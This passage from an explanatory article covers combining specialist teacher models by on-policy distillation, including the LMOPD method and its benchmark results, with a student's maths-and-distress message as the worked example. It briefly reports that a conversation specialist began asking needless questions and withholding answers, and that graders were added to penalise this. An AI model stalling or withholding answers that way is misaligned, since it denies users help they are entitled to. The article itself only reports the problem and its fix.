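The conversation specialist also began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation, because its tool-use training had sometimes required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. Reflection reduced this by adding graders that penalised the model for asking needless questions and for withholding answers. Different kinds of task can therefore interfere with each other even in the training of a specialist.

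To combine the two specialists, Reflection sent mathematics and coding prompts to the reasoning teacher and conversational prompts to the other. For instruction following, each teacher handled half the answers. The combined model kept nearly all of the reasoning:

| Test | Reasoning specialist | Conversation specialist | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.2 | – | 90.0 |
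| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and admitting ignorance) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The comparison with the specialists doesn't test conversation. Human raters preferred the combined model's replies 56.3% of the time when comparing them with GLM-5.2's, so it is at least competitive in conversation. But without the same figure for the specialist, we can't tell how much warmth or tact the combined model lost, if any.

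Reflection also looked for "split-braining", its term for the combined model behaving like one teacher or the other depending on what the prompt looks like. It placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the conversation specialist.

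The student's message is this kind of mixed prompt. The equation could be enough to trigger the reasoning specialist's style, while one sentence about feeling stupid might be too weak a cue to trigger the comforting one. The answer would then be correct but cold, even though the model could have comforted the student in a different conversation.

### Choosing a teacher for each answer

Mixed prompts are difficult for ordinary MOPD because it usually chooses the teacher by the type of prompt. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) chooses the teacher by what is wrong with the answer. Its method, LMOPD, puts the goals in strict order, checks each answer against them, and sends it to the teacher for the first goal it fails. If an answer passes every check, LMOPD leaves it alone.

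With correctness first, warmth second and brevity third, the four answers to the student would go to these teachers:

| Answer | Correct | Warm | Brief | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Warmth |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Brevity |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Accuracy |
| D | Yes | No | No | Warmth |

For goals with a continuous score, an answer fails if it scores below the average of its group.

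Choosing the right teacher doesn't prevent that teacher from doing harm. A warmth teacher might make a false confirmation more likely while correcting a cold answer. LMOPD therefore removes the part of its correction that opposes a teacher with higher priority. It writes each teacher's correction as a list of changes to the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens, adjusted so that their average is zero. If d is the chosen teacher's list and c is the higher-priority teacher's, it calculates

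d · c = the sum of the products of their matching entries

If this is negative, the two corrections conflict, and LMOPD replaces d with

d − (d · c / c · c) × c

Suppose the reply to the student is equally likely to begin with "Not" (as in "Not quite"), "Yes" or "You". The accuracy teacher wants to change the three log-probabilities by +1, −1 and 0, and the warmth teacher by −2, +1 and +1. Here d · c is −3 and c · c is 2, so LMOPD adds 1.5 times the accuracy teacher's correction to the warmth teacher's:

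| First word | Accuracy teacher | Warmth teacher | Warmth teacher after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Yes | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| You | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The warmth teacher no longer favours "Yes", a word that would probably lead to a false confirmation, but it still favours "You" as strongly as before. The reply might then begin "You're very close".

### How much LMOPD kept

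Jang and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics, using a Cohere model with about 30 billion parameters. The goals were correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness. When they combined two specialists, one for the first two goals and one for conciseness, the resulting model kept all of the accuracy gain (102.9%, with a standard error of 15.5) and 46.9% of the conciseness gain.

The second figure overstates the benefit of adding a conciseness teacher. The accuracy specialist alone had already achieved 39.2% of the conciseness gain, so the teacher added less than 8 points. The rule for removing conflicts also had almost no effect, since it could apply to only 0.6% of the answers.

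The rule was more important with four specialists, which covered correct reasoning, checking one's work, efficiency and conciseness:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct reasoning | Conciseness | Average of five goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMOPD | 90.6% | 88.6% | 28.0% | 39.6% |
| LMOPD without removing conflicts | 54.0% | 69.5% | 39.7% | 29.8% |
| Secondary rewards only for correct answers | 57.1% | 55.7% | 25.2% | 34.4% |
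| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 31.4% | 51.6% | 40.2% | 29.9% |
| GDPO, weight of 25 on correctness | −25.7% | 5.6% | 46.3% | 5.3% |
| Correct-reasoning specialist alone | 100% | 100% | 13.0% | 42.4% |

LMOPD kept about 90% of the accuracy gain, while the next best method, a conditional reward, kept about 57%. But the whole gain was only about 4 percentage points, from 71.1% to 75.2%, so the two methods differ by about 1.4 points. The standard errors are large enough that some of this difference could be chance.

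With equal weights, GDPO cut the average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, but accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. A weight of 25 on correctness prevented most of the drop in accuracy, which still ended slightly below its starting level.

The last row of the table shows that the correct-reasoning specialist alone had a slightly higher average across the five goals than LMOPD. The specialist was more accurate but less concise. LMOPD also scored slightly lower on checking and efficiency than the model did before training. A strict order protects the first goals well, but the lower ones may gain very little, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this order can leave later teachers with too few answers to correct. Conditional rewards have the same weakness on hard problems.

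### Cost, interference and control

Joint training is the simplest to organise because it needs only one run and produces one final model. The developer must put the rewards on comparable scales, as Yin and colleagues did by dividing the reward model's scores by 20, and must include enough conversation in the training data. Their results suggest that mixing mathematics with ordinary chat is unlikely to make the chat worse, and Naver's experience suggests that mixing can also protect reasoning.

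Stages are easier to adjust one at a time, but each new stage can undo part of an earlier one. Developers who train in stages should measure tone and accuracy after each one, because the final scores alone can't show which stage caused a loss. Mixing some earlier prompts into the later stage is a sensible precaution.

Training separate specialists takes the most computing resources. Upstage had to train twelve large models before combining them. It then kept copies of all twelve in ordinary computer memory and loaded them onto the graphics processors one at a time. Combining the specialists can be quick. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, MOPD matched the instruction-following specialist after about 25,000 examples of that task, while joint training needed at least 150,000 to come close. That comparison excludes the training of the specialists.

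The extra cost lets the developer train each specialist independently. If users complained about a new model's tone, as they did about GPT-5.2's, the developer could retrain the conversation specialist and repeat the last step without redoing the mathematics training. The team working on tone also wouldn't have to wait for the reasoning team. This would help most if tone had suffered because the company put its effort elsewhere, as Altman said it had. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the results are sensitive to differences between teacher and learner, so the new specialist should start from the same model as the others.

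For a company that already has separate teams and enough computing power, specialists seem worth the trouble. A smaller developer would probably do better to start with joint training. Either way, messages like the student's need special attention, because the reply has to be both accurate and kind. A developer using MOPD could train one specialist on such messages with rewards for both qualities, then use it as the teacher for those messages. The developer would still have to decide how to weight the two rewards or which should take priority.
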